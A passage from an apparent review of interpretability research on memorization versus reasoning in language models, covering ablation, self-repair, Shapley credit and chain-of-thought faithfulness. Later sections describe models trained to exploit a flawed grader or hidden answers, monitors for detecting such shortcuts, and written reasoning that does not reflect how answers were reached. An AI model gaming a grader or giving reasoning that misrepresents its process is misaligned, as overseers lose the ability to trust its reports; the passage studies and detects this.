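(log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂)

The margin is positive when the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, it is about −0.04. All seven models tested were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was close to zero.

The researchers then tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other. The table gives the share of the variation in preference that each predictor explained for Qwen3 4B on metric lengths. In the close comparisons, the longer length was at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

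| Predictor | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact margin | .690 | .022 |
| Exact differences in number and in unit | .712 | .063 |
| Coarse versions of the same differences | .836 | .749 |

The coarse version of a difference records only whether it exceeds certain thresholds. The exact differences in number and unit add up to the margin, so a model that used them precisely would always be right. The last row therefore suggests that the model uses these differences too crudely for close comparisons. A straight-line prediction from the margin might miss an abrupt switch from one answer to the other, but the coarse cues also did much better on close comparisons when the researchers allowed curved predictions.

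They also found patterns of activity that tracked the difference in number and the difference in unit. When they replaced these with patterns from other questions, the model's answers tended to change to match the new values. This worked better than replacing the patterns for the two converted lengths, which is good evidence that the model uses the separate differences. It is weaker evidence that it uses heuristics, because adding the two differences is a correct method.

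Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that heuristics and exact computation "may coexist within the same LM". A version of Qwen3 4B that writes out its reasoning often converted the units explicitly. The paper's percentages compare how well different explanations predict the model's preferences, not how many of its answers come from heuristics and how many from exact computation.

### The middle step of a two-step question

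In the Dallas question, Lindsey and colleagues swapped the intermediate fact, Texas, for California. They also suppressed the features for Dallas, which weakened the features for Texas but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital. Claude then named other state capitals, which is further evidence that it uses the two-step route and not only the shortcut.

Other models may depend more on shortcuts. Pan and colleagues describe experiments by Sohee Yang and colleagues in which models formed a representation of the intermediate fact when they reasoned in two steps, but not when they could jump straight to the answer. Removing the shortcuts cut performance by nearly a factor of three. Pan and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent reasoning is illusory. This may be less true of newer models, which did far better than older ones on Greenblatt's multi-step questions.

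Studies of two-step questions had suggested that models find the intermediate fact in early layers and use it in later ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* on questions with up to four steps. They used Patchscopes, which copies a model's activity at one token into a different prompt that asks for a description. If the model then describes Texas, for example, the copied activity contained information about Texas.

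The table shows the average first layer at which each fact was readable in Llama 3 8B. It covers questions that the model answered correctly and for which it had learned every separate fact.

| Steps in the question | First intermediate fact, read at the subject's name | Final answer, read at the end of the question |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 |

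On two-step questions, the intermediate fact was readable before the final answer, as expected. On four-step questions, the final answer was readable before the first intermediate fact, which can't happen if the model completes each step before starting the next. Liu and colleagues propose that the last words of a question activate likely answers early, and deeper layers then select among them.

An early answer may not affect the output, so the researchers also corrupted activity at different points and measured how much the correct answer's probability fell. In GPT-J, the weaker of the two models tested, corrupting the early layers did more damage at the end of the question than at the subject's name, especially on questions with more steps. In Llama 3, it did much less damage at the end than at the name. The jump to the answer therefore seems to matter in GPT-J, while Llama 3 seems to depend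 more on what happens at the subject's name. Both models are small by current standards. Patchscopes can also give noisy results in early layers, although the inversion on four-step questions remained after the researchers filtered out doubtful readings.

### One direction for reasoning and memory

The experiments described so far concern particular kinds of question. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a division between reasoning and memorization that applies to all of them.

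They took questions that mainly call for reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?", and questions that mainly call for memory, such as one about the capital of the United States. GPT-4o sorted the questions from one large exam by giving each a score from 0 to 1. At a given layer, the researchers averaged the activity at the last token of each kind of question and subtracted:

*r* = average for reasoning questions − average for memory questions

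The result, *r*, is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of differences across the numbers that represent a token. When a model's activity on a question lay further along this direction, GPT-4o tended to rate the question as requiring more reasoning (rank correlation 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B).

This shows that the models distinguish the two kinds of question, but not how they answer them, because the researchers measured the activity before the models began to answer. A direction that only separated calculation from general knowledge could give similar correlations, although the one they found also worked across several subjects and languages.

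The researchers then steered the models by adding a multiple of *r*, positive or negative, to the activity at every token of the question. They tested four models on six sets of questions. Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations, by 0.8 to 15.5 points, and stayed the same in the other two. However, they steered toward reasoning on the reasoning sets and toward memory on the memory sets, and tuned the strength in advance. The gains show that steering can improve accuracy, but not that steering toward one ability harms the other.

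Another experiment tested this more directly by pushing the models in both directions on the same question sets. Pushing toward memory improved accuracy on the memory questions from the large exam. It lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems, and the drop was larger on *GSM-Symbolic*, which changes the names and numbers, than on the original problems. Hong and colleagues infer that the models had partly memorized the originals. That is reasonable, but the new problems could also be slightly harder and so more sensitive to any disturbance.

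The direction therefore affects the answers. But its effect on accuracy does not measure the share of answers that came from reasoning, because pushing along it creates activity that the model would not otherwise have had.

### Separating the weights instead of the activity

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) divides a model's weights instead. The loss is the prediction error that training reduces. Its curvature is how sharply that error rises when the weights move in a given direction.

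Suppose a small change to one combination of weights raises the error by 1 unit on each of 1,000 texts, and a change to another combination raises it by 50 units on a single memorized text and has no effect on the others. The average increase is 1 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. So combinations with low average curvature are a good place to look for memorized text, even if they matter greatly for a few passages. The researchers removed these combinations and kept those with high curvature.

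The edited model recited less of its training text. Before the edit, it completed a website's standard wording with "item has been saved to read later from any device". Afterwards it wrote "item is currently saved to", which is fluent but not recited. Another method for removing memorized text made the model repeat the word "measure" on the same prompt.

The edit also harmed arithmetic and factual recall, but largely spared logical reasoning and finding facts in a supplied text. Since removing these weights made arithmetic worse, the model must have been using them for it. But the model need not have memorized each sum. Features such as the one for 6 plus 9 are useful for only a small part of all text, so the weights behind them could have low average curvature too.

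The two general ways of separating reasoning from memory treat arithmetic differently. Hong and colleagues treated a simple calculation as a typical reasoning question, while the curvature edit affects arithmetic much as it affects factual recall. Neither measures how much reasoning or memory contributed to a particular answer.

### Computed, mixed or copied

A probe may also compute an answer that the model didn't. If a probe can read the number 8 from a model's activity on a question about 3 plus 5, the model may have computed the sum, or its activity may contain only a 3 and a 5, which the probe combines. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tests for this with minimal pairs, prompts that differ in a single token.

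The first experiment used sets of ten mathematics questions that were identical except for the last digit of one number. A probe that compared questions within a set identified that digit from the model's activity at the end of the prompt, with an average accuracy of 79–88% in three of the four models. An ordinary probe, which uses one question at a time, was 12–27% accurate, where chance is 10%. The activity may therefore contain information that an ordinary probe fails to detect.

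A probe's success can also mislead, because words and numbers from the question can be read at the end of the prompt even when the model doesn't need them to answer. In one model, a probe at that position identified a color word from an irrelevant sentence with 99–100% accuracy.

Shalev Merin therefore applies three tests to a value that seems to be computed:

- A probe should read it better than copies of the inputs would allow.
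- It should change with the operation. If "gave her 5 more stickers" becomes "took 5 of her stickers", a computed sum should become a difference, while a general mixture of the two numbers need not.
- Replacing it with the value from another question should change the answer accordingly. Any trace of the copied input has to stay out of the replacement, because it could change the answer by itself.

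In the replacement test, Qwen2.5 7B had to name the capital of the country in which a city lies. Replacing the activity that represented the country at the city's name with activity for another country changed the answer to that other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 cases. A probe could also read the country at the last token of the question, with 92–100% accuracy in the later layers, but replacing it there had no effect. Up to layer 20 of 28, even replacing all of the activity at that token did not change the answer.

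The evidence was weaker for word problems such as "Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13". Ouro 1.4B, a model that runs the same layers several times, carried a signal that tracked the result of the unwritten first step (here 60) and changed with the operation. But the signal accounted for less than 1% of the variation that remained after removing the copies and the answer, and it might be the final answer with the 13 added back. Replacing the signal changed the answer in about 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement, so it is unclear whether the model uses the signal.

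The last application concerns a claim by Kudo and colleagues that models work out intermediate results only while writing a chain of thought. In their problems, one equation gives an intermediate result, *b*, and the answer is *k* + *b* or *k* − *b*. Suppose *k* = 1 and *b* = 5 in one problem, and *k* = 3 and *b* = 3 in another, so that *k* + *b* is 6 in both. If the model carries *b* forward, replacing the first problem's *b* with the second's should produce 1 + 3 = 4, which is not the original answer to either problem.

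Shalev Merin had Qwen2.5 7B answer without a chain of thought and replaced all the activity at the five tokens between the equation for *b* and the token just before the answer. This produced the predicted answer in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs, while replacing the activity at one of the original numbers in the equation produced it in 88–90%. The model therefore does not seem to carry *b* forward by itself, which fits Kudo and colleagues' claim.

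In pairs with the same *k* but different answers, replacing the five tokens produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases. The model may therefore carry a weaker signal that depends on *b*, such as an early version of the answer. An ordinary probe read *b* with up to 58% accuracy at the last token of the prompt, but replacing the activity there had no effect on the answer, so the probe would have pointed to the wrong place. These results come from one model and single-digit problems.

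## Do the contributions of a network's parts add up to the whole?

Researchers can measure how much one part of a network overlaps with the rest by removing that part, then removing everything else instead, and comparing the results. This works only if the remaining parts go on working as before. Psychologists have to assume how often recollection and the automatic process overlap, because they can't switch off only a person's recollection.

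### Removing a part and keeping only that part

In the example of 100 questions, removing reasoning costs 20 of the model's 80 correct answers, while keeping only reasoning gives 60. The two measurements differ by the interaction:

interaction = score with both − score with recall only − score with reasoning only + score with neither

Here the interaction is 80 − 60 − 60 + 0 = −40. Reasoning alone gives 60 answers, and adding the interaction to that leaves 20, which is how many answers the model loses without reasoning.

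The same term appears in causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. According to *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026), the most widely used model in that field has no interaction, so the separate effects add up to the total. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a version with a separate interaction term, which does not assign the interaction to any of the variables. With this term included, the effects add up to the total even when the intermediate variables depend on each other.

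The sign of the interaction depends on how the parts combine. In this table, the network scores 1 with both parts and 0 with neither.

| How the parts combine | Cost of removing one | Score with only one | Interaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Each part adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both parts are necessary | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these arrangements OR, ADDER and AND gates. It proves that tests which remove parts can't fully recover OR gates, and tests which restore parts can't fully recover AND gates.

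Processes can be independent even when their contributions don't add up. If we count correct answers, the interaction is −*B*, where *B* is the overlap in the process dissociation equations. The contributions add up only if *B* is zero, a condition called exclusivity. Independent processes usually overlap, so their separate scores add up to more than they achieve together. To test independence, a researcher has to compare the overlap with the product *RA*. In the 100 questions, the overlap is 0.40 and the product is 0.36, so the processes are slightly dependent.

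### Memorization and calculation in a small network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) made early use of both measurements in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from 0 after 112, so that 100 + 50 = 37. The network trained on 30% of all possible pairs. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others, and it needed about 10,000 passes through the training pairs to learn to answer nearly all of those. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

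Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished network's method. It represents each number as a rotation around a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. For the pair *a* and *b*, each possible answer *c* gets a score that is approximately a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

for five values of *k*, the network's key frequencies. All five cosines reach their maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. A wrong answer may come close at some frequencies, but not at all five.

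The researchers then split the output scores into the components at the five key frequencies and everything else. They measured the network's prediction error using only the key frequencies and a constant, which they called the *restricted loss*. They also measured its error on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed, which they called the *excluded loss*. Memorized answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect them.

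| Passes through the training pairs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400: memorization | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400: the method forms | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000: cleanup | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Performance on the training pairs was steady from the second phase onward, but the rising excluded loss shows that it increasingly depended on calculation rather than memorization. The test loss stayed high even as the restricted loss began to fall, presumably because leftover memorization still interfered with the answers to unseen pairs. Even in the finished network, keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was making the answers slightly worse.

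This case is unusually favorable because the two sets of components add up exactly to the original scores, and because the researchers edited the output itself, so no later layer could react to the change. They also had to know the finished method before they could look for it earlier in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, says that such measures usually depend on this hindsight, and that grokking is still the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated them most completely.

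### Two routes from a date to an answer

Contributions can also come close to adding up in a full language model. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. In four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, they found that the year affects the answer by two routes. Information about the year reaches the last token either directly or through the tokens of the player's name.

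To separate the routes, the researchers stopped all but a chosen set of later tokens from attending to the year. They measured the correct answer's lead in score over an answer that was right for another year, and how much each route increased that lead when it was the only one open. In three models, the two gains added up to within 5% of the gain with both routes open. In the fourth, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the sum fell 7% short. Together, the routes recovered between 0.69 and 0.90 of the year's effect in the unmodified model. The rest of the effect required other tokens to attend to the year.

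Because the routes interact so little, removing a route and keeping only that route give similar estimates of its contribution, so it makes sense to speak of a route's share. The route through the name supplied 64–75% of the combined gain for questions about who held an office, but only 20–46% for questions about sports teams. Weakening the route through the name did not make the direct route stronger. The direct route's contribution changed by between −0.045 and 0.010 of the full effect, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

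But the routes are not independent across questions. Both routes helped on 73–82% of the questions where at least one did. Questions where both helped were 4–9 percentage points more common than if the routes were independent. As with the easy and hard words, a formula that assumes independence would therefore be biased when applied to the pooled results, even though neither route affects the other.

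These results measure increases in a score, which can rise without changing the answer, as the example of Austin and Houston showed. Niwa and colleagues also used only questions that the models answered correctly, all in one English sentence pattern. Both routes select among stored facts, so the percentages do not measure how much of the answers comes from recall and how much from reasoning.

### Memorized mistakes that depend on correct calculation

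In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested recall and reasoning directly by giving small transformers wrong answers to memorize. One model learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had a false sum, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. No rule leads to 7143, so the model could produce it only by memorizing it.

The model first learned to add. At that stage it gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the false examples, although it had never seen their true sums. Later it memorized the false answers. But when the researchers then read the answer's first digit from the third of the model's four layers, they still got the correct digit for about half of the false examples and the memorized one for only about 10%. By the last layer, the memorized digit had almost completely replaced the correct one.

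Another model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To reason, it had to work out that the mentor is Drew and then find Drew's crush. When Du and colleagues removed the information about Drew from the model's activity, it became worse at reasoning and also at reproducing memorized false answers. The effect on memorized answers was smaller but still substantial, even though the model could have linked those answers to the wording of the question without using Drew.

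In this model, removing a reasoning step also removes some recall. Suppose the removal eliminates 30 answers that the model had reasoned out and 10 that it had memorized. Attributing the whole loss to reasoning would credit it with 40 answers instead of 30. A similar dependence occurs in word-stem completion when people use the generate-recognize strategy, in which they can recollect only a word that has already come to mind automatically. The dependence in this model runs in the opposite direction, because recall uses an intermediate result of reasoning.

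Memorization can be reduced with little effect on reasoning, at least for addition. When the researchers replaced the activity of the neurons in one of the higher layers with activity from before the model had memorized the false sums, memorization fell sharply and addition hardly changed. The two processes therefore look separable in this test, even though removing reasoning also disrupts memorization. These models had only four and eight layers and no other training, and large models may store their memories differently.

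### When other parts compensate

Removing a part can also understate what it does. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-weight model as it completed factual statements. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's top-ranked token. The total effect is how much that score falls when researchers ablate the layer and let the rest of the network respond. If later layers also used the ablated layer's output, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was usually smaller. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost score.

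Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair on ordinary text when they removed single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalization, a step that divides the network's activity by its overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so normalization enlarges what is left.

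The best-studied example is a task in which GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) that removing all three lowers Mary's lead over John only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

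Philosophers call this problem preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so by the usual test her throw made no difference. One solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and then ask what would have happened without Suzy's throw. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the GPT-2 heads. Under ordinary removal, the backups have a larger effect (0.74) than the main heads (0.14). When selected later parts are also held at their normal values, the main heads have the larger effect (1.16, against 0.60 for the backups).

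The effect of keeping only one head can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 on normal prompts and on altered ones in which no name was repeated. To remove a head, they replaced its activity on the normal prompt with its activity on the altered one. To keep only that head, they put its normal activity into the run on the altered prompt. One of the main heads had an effect of 2.575 when they kept only that head but 0.294 when they removed it, an interaction of −2.281. Heads that detect the repeated name did almost nothing when restored alone, because they work through other heads, but removing them did harm. Either measurement alone would therefore miss heads that matter.

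A group of heads can help or harm depending on which other heads are present. Removing the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 4.75, while removing all 144 of the model's heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the lead by 1.44 when the 26 were working but lowered it by 1.08 when the 26 were removed, so no single number describes their contribution.

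Compensation corresponds to a failure of invariance in process dissociation, the assumption that each process is equally strong in both tests. Suppose recollection has a strength of 0.60 in both tests, but the automatic process rises from 0.30 in the inclusion test to 0.60 in the exclusion test. Even if the processes are independent within each test, *I* is 0.72 and *E* is 0.24, so the equations give *R* = 0.48. This underestimates recollection because the automatic process became stronger, just as a head looks unimportant when its backups take over.

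### Backups or counterweights?

The name "self-repair" suggests that dormant parts switch on after the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of these parts are active all along and oppose the part that the researcher removes. When that part goes, so does the opposition. Removal can have the same effect in both cases:

| | Part's own contribution | Other part before | Total before | Other part after | Total after | Cost of removal |
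|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Backup | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Counterweight | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

If the other part is a backup, the ablated part was supplying 0.5, and the 0.2 measured by removing it understates its role. If the other part is a counterweight, 0.2 accurately measures the ablated part's net contribution to the working network, because the counterweight always canceled 0.3 of what it added.

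To tell dormant backups from counterweights, Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal gradually instead of deleting it. A backup should do nothing until the signal falls far enough, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion from the start. In each of four models judging whether statements were true or false, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. The researchers weakened these neurons' signal in steps and then reversed it. Of 81 later units they examined, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three levels of the signal also predicted the response at levels in between.

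This is good evidence for counterweights in that task, but the researchers selected units linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. In GPT-2's task with names, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* describes a mixture. After the main heads were removed, one backup head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from hurting the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures the release of known suppressing heads separately from the response of all other parts. When ten heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, those other parts supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 points of repair, though some of them could be unidentified counterweights.

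### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value divides a total even when the contributions interact, and it gave recall and reasoning 40 answers each in the example of 100 questions. To calculate it, a researcher adds the parts one at a time, records how much each part raises the score when it arrives, and averages over every possible order. With two processes there are only two orders. Reasoning adds 60 answers if it comes first and 20 if recall is already there:

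Shapley value of reasoning = ½ × 60 + ½ × 20 = 40

For two parts, the calculation is the same as taking what each gives alone and adding half the interaction (60 − 20 = 40).

The Shapley value of 40 is the average of two gains from adding reasoning, one with recall already available and one without it. Removing reasoning, or keeping only reasoning, would give a different number. Another model might answer 40 questions only by recall and 40 others only by reasoning. Its Shapley values would also be 40 and 40, but on new material of the same difficulty it would get 40 questions right, while the first model would get 60. In the earlier table, each part's Shapley value is 0.5 in all three rows, including the one where neither part can do anything without the other.

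The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. Suppose recall consists of two duplicate mechanisms, either of which can supply every recalled answer. The 40 questions that recall and reasoning could both answer now have three possible sources, and each gets a third of the credit. Reasoning's value falls from 40 to 33.3, and the two recall mechanisms together rise to 46.7, although the model's answers have not changed. Networks with backup heads contain duplicates of roughly this kind, so dividing credit among heads can give different shares than dividing it among processes.

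## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached the answer?

Experiments on individual heads and neurons require access to a network's activity, but most people who use a model can see only its text. If a chain of thought reliably showed how the model reached its answer, people could tell reasoning from recall just by reading it. To test whether chains of thought are this reliable, researchers have changed the written steps or the question and checked whether the answer also changed.

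### Planting an error

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, used a design close to Jacoby's exclusion test. They took correct solutions that three models had written to mathematical word problems, changed a number, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In one solution, they changed 60 ÷ 4 = 15 to 60 ÷ 4 = 16. A model that relied only on the altered text would get the answer wrong, so a right answer means that something else influenced it.

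The researchers read the continuations and classed a recovery as acknowledged if the model pointed out the mistake before correcting it, or silent if it reached the right answer without mentioning a mistake. They then tried to make errors easier to notice or expect. In one experiment they added 101 to the correct number instead of 1, and in another they put ten typing errors into the earlier text.

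| | Larger error: acknowledged | Larger error: silent | Typing errors: acknowledged | Typing errors: silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Rose | Fell | Rose | Fell |
| Claude 3 Opus | Fell slightly | Rose | Fell slightly | Rose |
| Llama 3 70B | Rose slightly | Rose | Fell slightly | Rose |

Both changes increased the total number of recoveries in every model. They also affected the two kinds of recovery differently, although the difference was not significant for typing errors in Llama (*p* = .07). Yee and colleagues conclude that models have two distinct modes of reasoning, one that the text captures and one that it doesn't. They also write that whatever raised one kind of recovery lowered the other. That describes GPT-4 well, but larger errors increased both kinds in Llama.

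### Do opposite effects prove two processes?

As with state-trace analysis, opposite effects on two measures rule out a single process only if neither measure ever falls as that process gets stronger. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a proof for that case. The number of silent recoveries doesn't meet this condition because each response belongs to only one category. When a model starts to comment on errors it used to fix silently, the silent count goes down.

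Suppose a model has a single internal signal that something is wrong, which varies from problem to problem along a bell curve. It corrects the number if the signal passes a lower threshold, and also mentions the mistake if the signal passes a higher one. If the thresholds are one standard deviation apart and a larger error raises the average signal by the same amount, two models could respond as follows:

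| | Acknowledged | Silent | No recovery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitive model, small error | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| Sensitive model, large error | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| Insensitive model, small error | 1% | 6% | 93% |
| Insensitive model, large error | 7% | 24% | 69% |

The sensitive model behaves like GPT-4 and the insensitive one like Llama, although both have only one process. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* describes the same explanation for why people say they "remember" a word or merely "know" they have seen it.

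*Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* discusses a stricter pattern, proposed by Dunn and Kirsner, in which two measures move together in some conditions and in opposite directions in others. This pattern is informative even if researchers don't know whether a measure rises or falls with the underlying process. But it doesn't help here, because silent recoveries rise and then fall as the signal gets stronger.

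A fairer test compares acknowledged recoveries with all recoveries, since a stronger signal can't lower either. In Claude, larger errors increased total recoveries but slightly reduced acknowledged ones. Typing errors had the same effect in Claude and Llama. One signal with fixed thresholds can't produce that result, so these small declines are better evidence for a second process than GPT-4's striking reversal.

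The models' tendency to comment on errors could also have changed. When told to watch for mistakes and fix them, all three models made more acknowledged recoveries and generally fewer silent ones, while the total changed little. The instruction seems to have mainly affected whether the models mentioned errors, not whether they corrected them.

A model can sometimes recover silently by copying a number, without hidden calculation. In some problems, the researchers altered a number that had already appeared correctly in the question or the earlier text, so the model could copy the original.

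### Cutting the reasoning short

Researchers can also leave the written steps unchanged but show the model only some of them. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* did this in 11 languages with models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The researchers cut off each chain of thought at regular intervals, showing the model from none to all of the text, and made it answer immediately. They used 250 school problems and a harder set from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

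A model might write the answer early and then continue checking it. The researchers therefore also calculated a "latent reasoning score", which counts only correct answers that had not yet appeared in the visible text. If *a*(*r*) is the accuracy when the model sees a proportion *r* of its chain, and *g*(*r*) is the proportion of those correct answers already in the text, the score is:

∫₀¹ *a*(*r*)[1 − *g*(*r*)] d*r*

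This is an average over all the places where the chain could be cut. The largest of these models, with 32 billion weights, had these results:

| | Average accuracy | Latent reasoning score |
|---|---:|---:|
| School problems, English | .75 | .53 |
| School problems, Swahili | .38 | .30 |
| Competition problems, English | .18 | .06 |
| Competition problems, Swahili | .01 | .00 |

On school problems, the model could often give the correct answer well before that answer appeared in its written reasoning. In English and several other widely used languages, its accuracy was about 20% even with no written steps. On competition problems, it was rarely correct until the answer appeared in its reasoning.

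The score overstates how much of the work the model did without writing it down. Suppose the text has established that Maya had 60 stickers and used 13. The answer, 47, has not appeared, but the model needs only one subtraction to reach it. The results with no written steps are therefore better evidence of hidden computation than the score is.

A low score can also be misleading. Nemotron 32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, averaged .88 on the English school problems but had a latent reasoning score of only .11. It often wrote the right answer in the first fifth of its chain, so the score is little help in judging whether it could have answered without the text.

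Answers that need no written steps could also come from memory. To check this, the researchers took the school problems that a model had solved without any steps in at least one of ten attempts, and changed one number in each so that the old answer should be wrong. Without written steps, the 32-billion-weight model still gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts on 32% of the English problems. When it could write new steps, this fell to 20%. When the researchers rephrased the problems without changing their meaning, the model solved 81% without written steps and 99% with them.

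The researchers conclude that the models partly memorized the problems but mostly recomputed the answers. The results on rephrased problems support this. The results on problems with changed numbers are weaker evidence, because the study reports only how often the models gave the old answer. A model that gave a different wrong answer every time would appear not to rely on memory. The 32% is also an upper limit on memorization, since about a tenth of the edits accidentally left the correct answer unchanged.

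### Supplying the answer and taking it away

Researchers can control one source of a model's answer by putting the answer in the prompt. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 158 Chinese questions, each a subtly altered version of a familiar one. Five models averaged 89.5% when the prompt included the correct answer and 28.6% when it didn't. Across the ten models tested with the answer supplied, only about 20% of responses cited it.

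Wu and colleagues also gave the five models a full chain of reasoning with the final answer masked wherever it appeared, and accuracy was 57.8%. They infer that models' memories are tied mainly to answers rather than to patterns of reasoning. But when the answer was visible, the models could read it in the prompt, so their use of it tells us little about what they had memorized. The masked reasoning also doubled their accuracy, so they were not relying only on supplied answers.

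In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) told small models that a Stanford professor thought a certain answer was correct, then removed this hint. They classed an individual response as shortcut reasoning if the model was right only with the hint, and as faithful reasoning if it was right without it.

This test identifies answers the model would not have reached without the hint. It misses cases where the model copied the hint but could also have solved the question itself. The same overlap made the shares ambiguous in the example of 100 questions. The researchers made such cases less common by choosing questions that were difficult for a model of similar size.

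The researchers created two other kinds of shortcut by training models with reinforcement learning. In one, the prompt contained the answer without pointing it out, for instance as the question number of a math problem. In the other, the automatic grader had a flaw, such as accepting any number divisible by 5. For the second kind, they removed the flaw and checked whether the same answer still passed.

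### Confidence that rises too early

A model that has taken its answer from a hint may settle on it before writing any useful steps. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues interrupted the chain of thought after each step and made the model begin its answer. If *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i* at that point, their measure of confidence is:

Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Confidence here is the negative entropy of the model's probability distribution over tokens. It is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and lower when the probability is spread over many tokens. Computing it doesn't require the correct answer or the model's own report of its confidence. The researchers plotted confidence against progress through the reasoning chain and used the area under the curve to detect shortcuts.

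Confidence tended to be high from the start in shortcut cases and to rise more gradually in faithful ones. The next table compares this method with using GPT-4o as a monitor to read Qwen2.5 3B's written reasoning. The F1 score combines the share of flagged responses that were shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

| F1 score | Mathematics: monitor | Mathematics: confidence | Code: monitor | Code: confidence |
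|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Professor's hint | .641 | .732 | .627 | .633 |
| Answer in the prompt without comment | .622 | .904 | .384 | .748 |
| Flawed grader | .602 | .906 | .522 | .796 |

Confidence was much more informative than the text when the models had learned a shortcut in training. It helped less with the professor's hint and hardly at all on code.

Early confidence doesn't show how a model got its answer. The truncation study found that models could solve some school problems without writing any steps, so a model may also be confident early because it memorized the answer or computed it internally. Early confidence was more suspicious in Zhang and colleagues' experiments than it would be on easy questions, because they used difficult ones.

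### Correct steps and a wrong answer

A chain of thought can contain no mistakes and still end in the wrong answer. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave models logic problems in which some operators had invented names. For example, "A TARN B" is true only if A and B are both false. The prompt defined each operator, and the model had to apply it up to ten times in a row.

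Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors on 450 problems with seven operations. Each time, it worked through all seven steps correctly, reached "True", and then answered "False". Given the same steps in a new conversation and asked for the value of the last one, Claude was right all 31 times and GPT-4o was right 30 times. The same mismatch between steps and answer appeared in 17 of Claude's 19 errors on problems that mixed operators.

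Rao and colleagues describe these chains of reasoning as both faithful and correct. However, the written result pointed to "True" and Claude answered "False", so something else must also have influenced the answer. All 31 errors were in this direction, which suggests a bias toward "False" that the written steps did not overcome.

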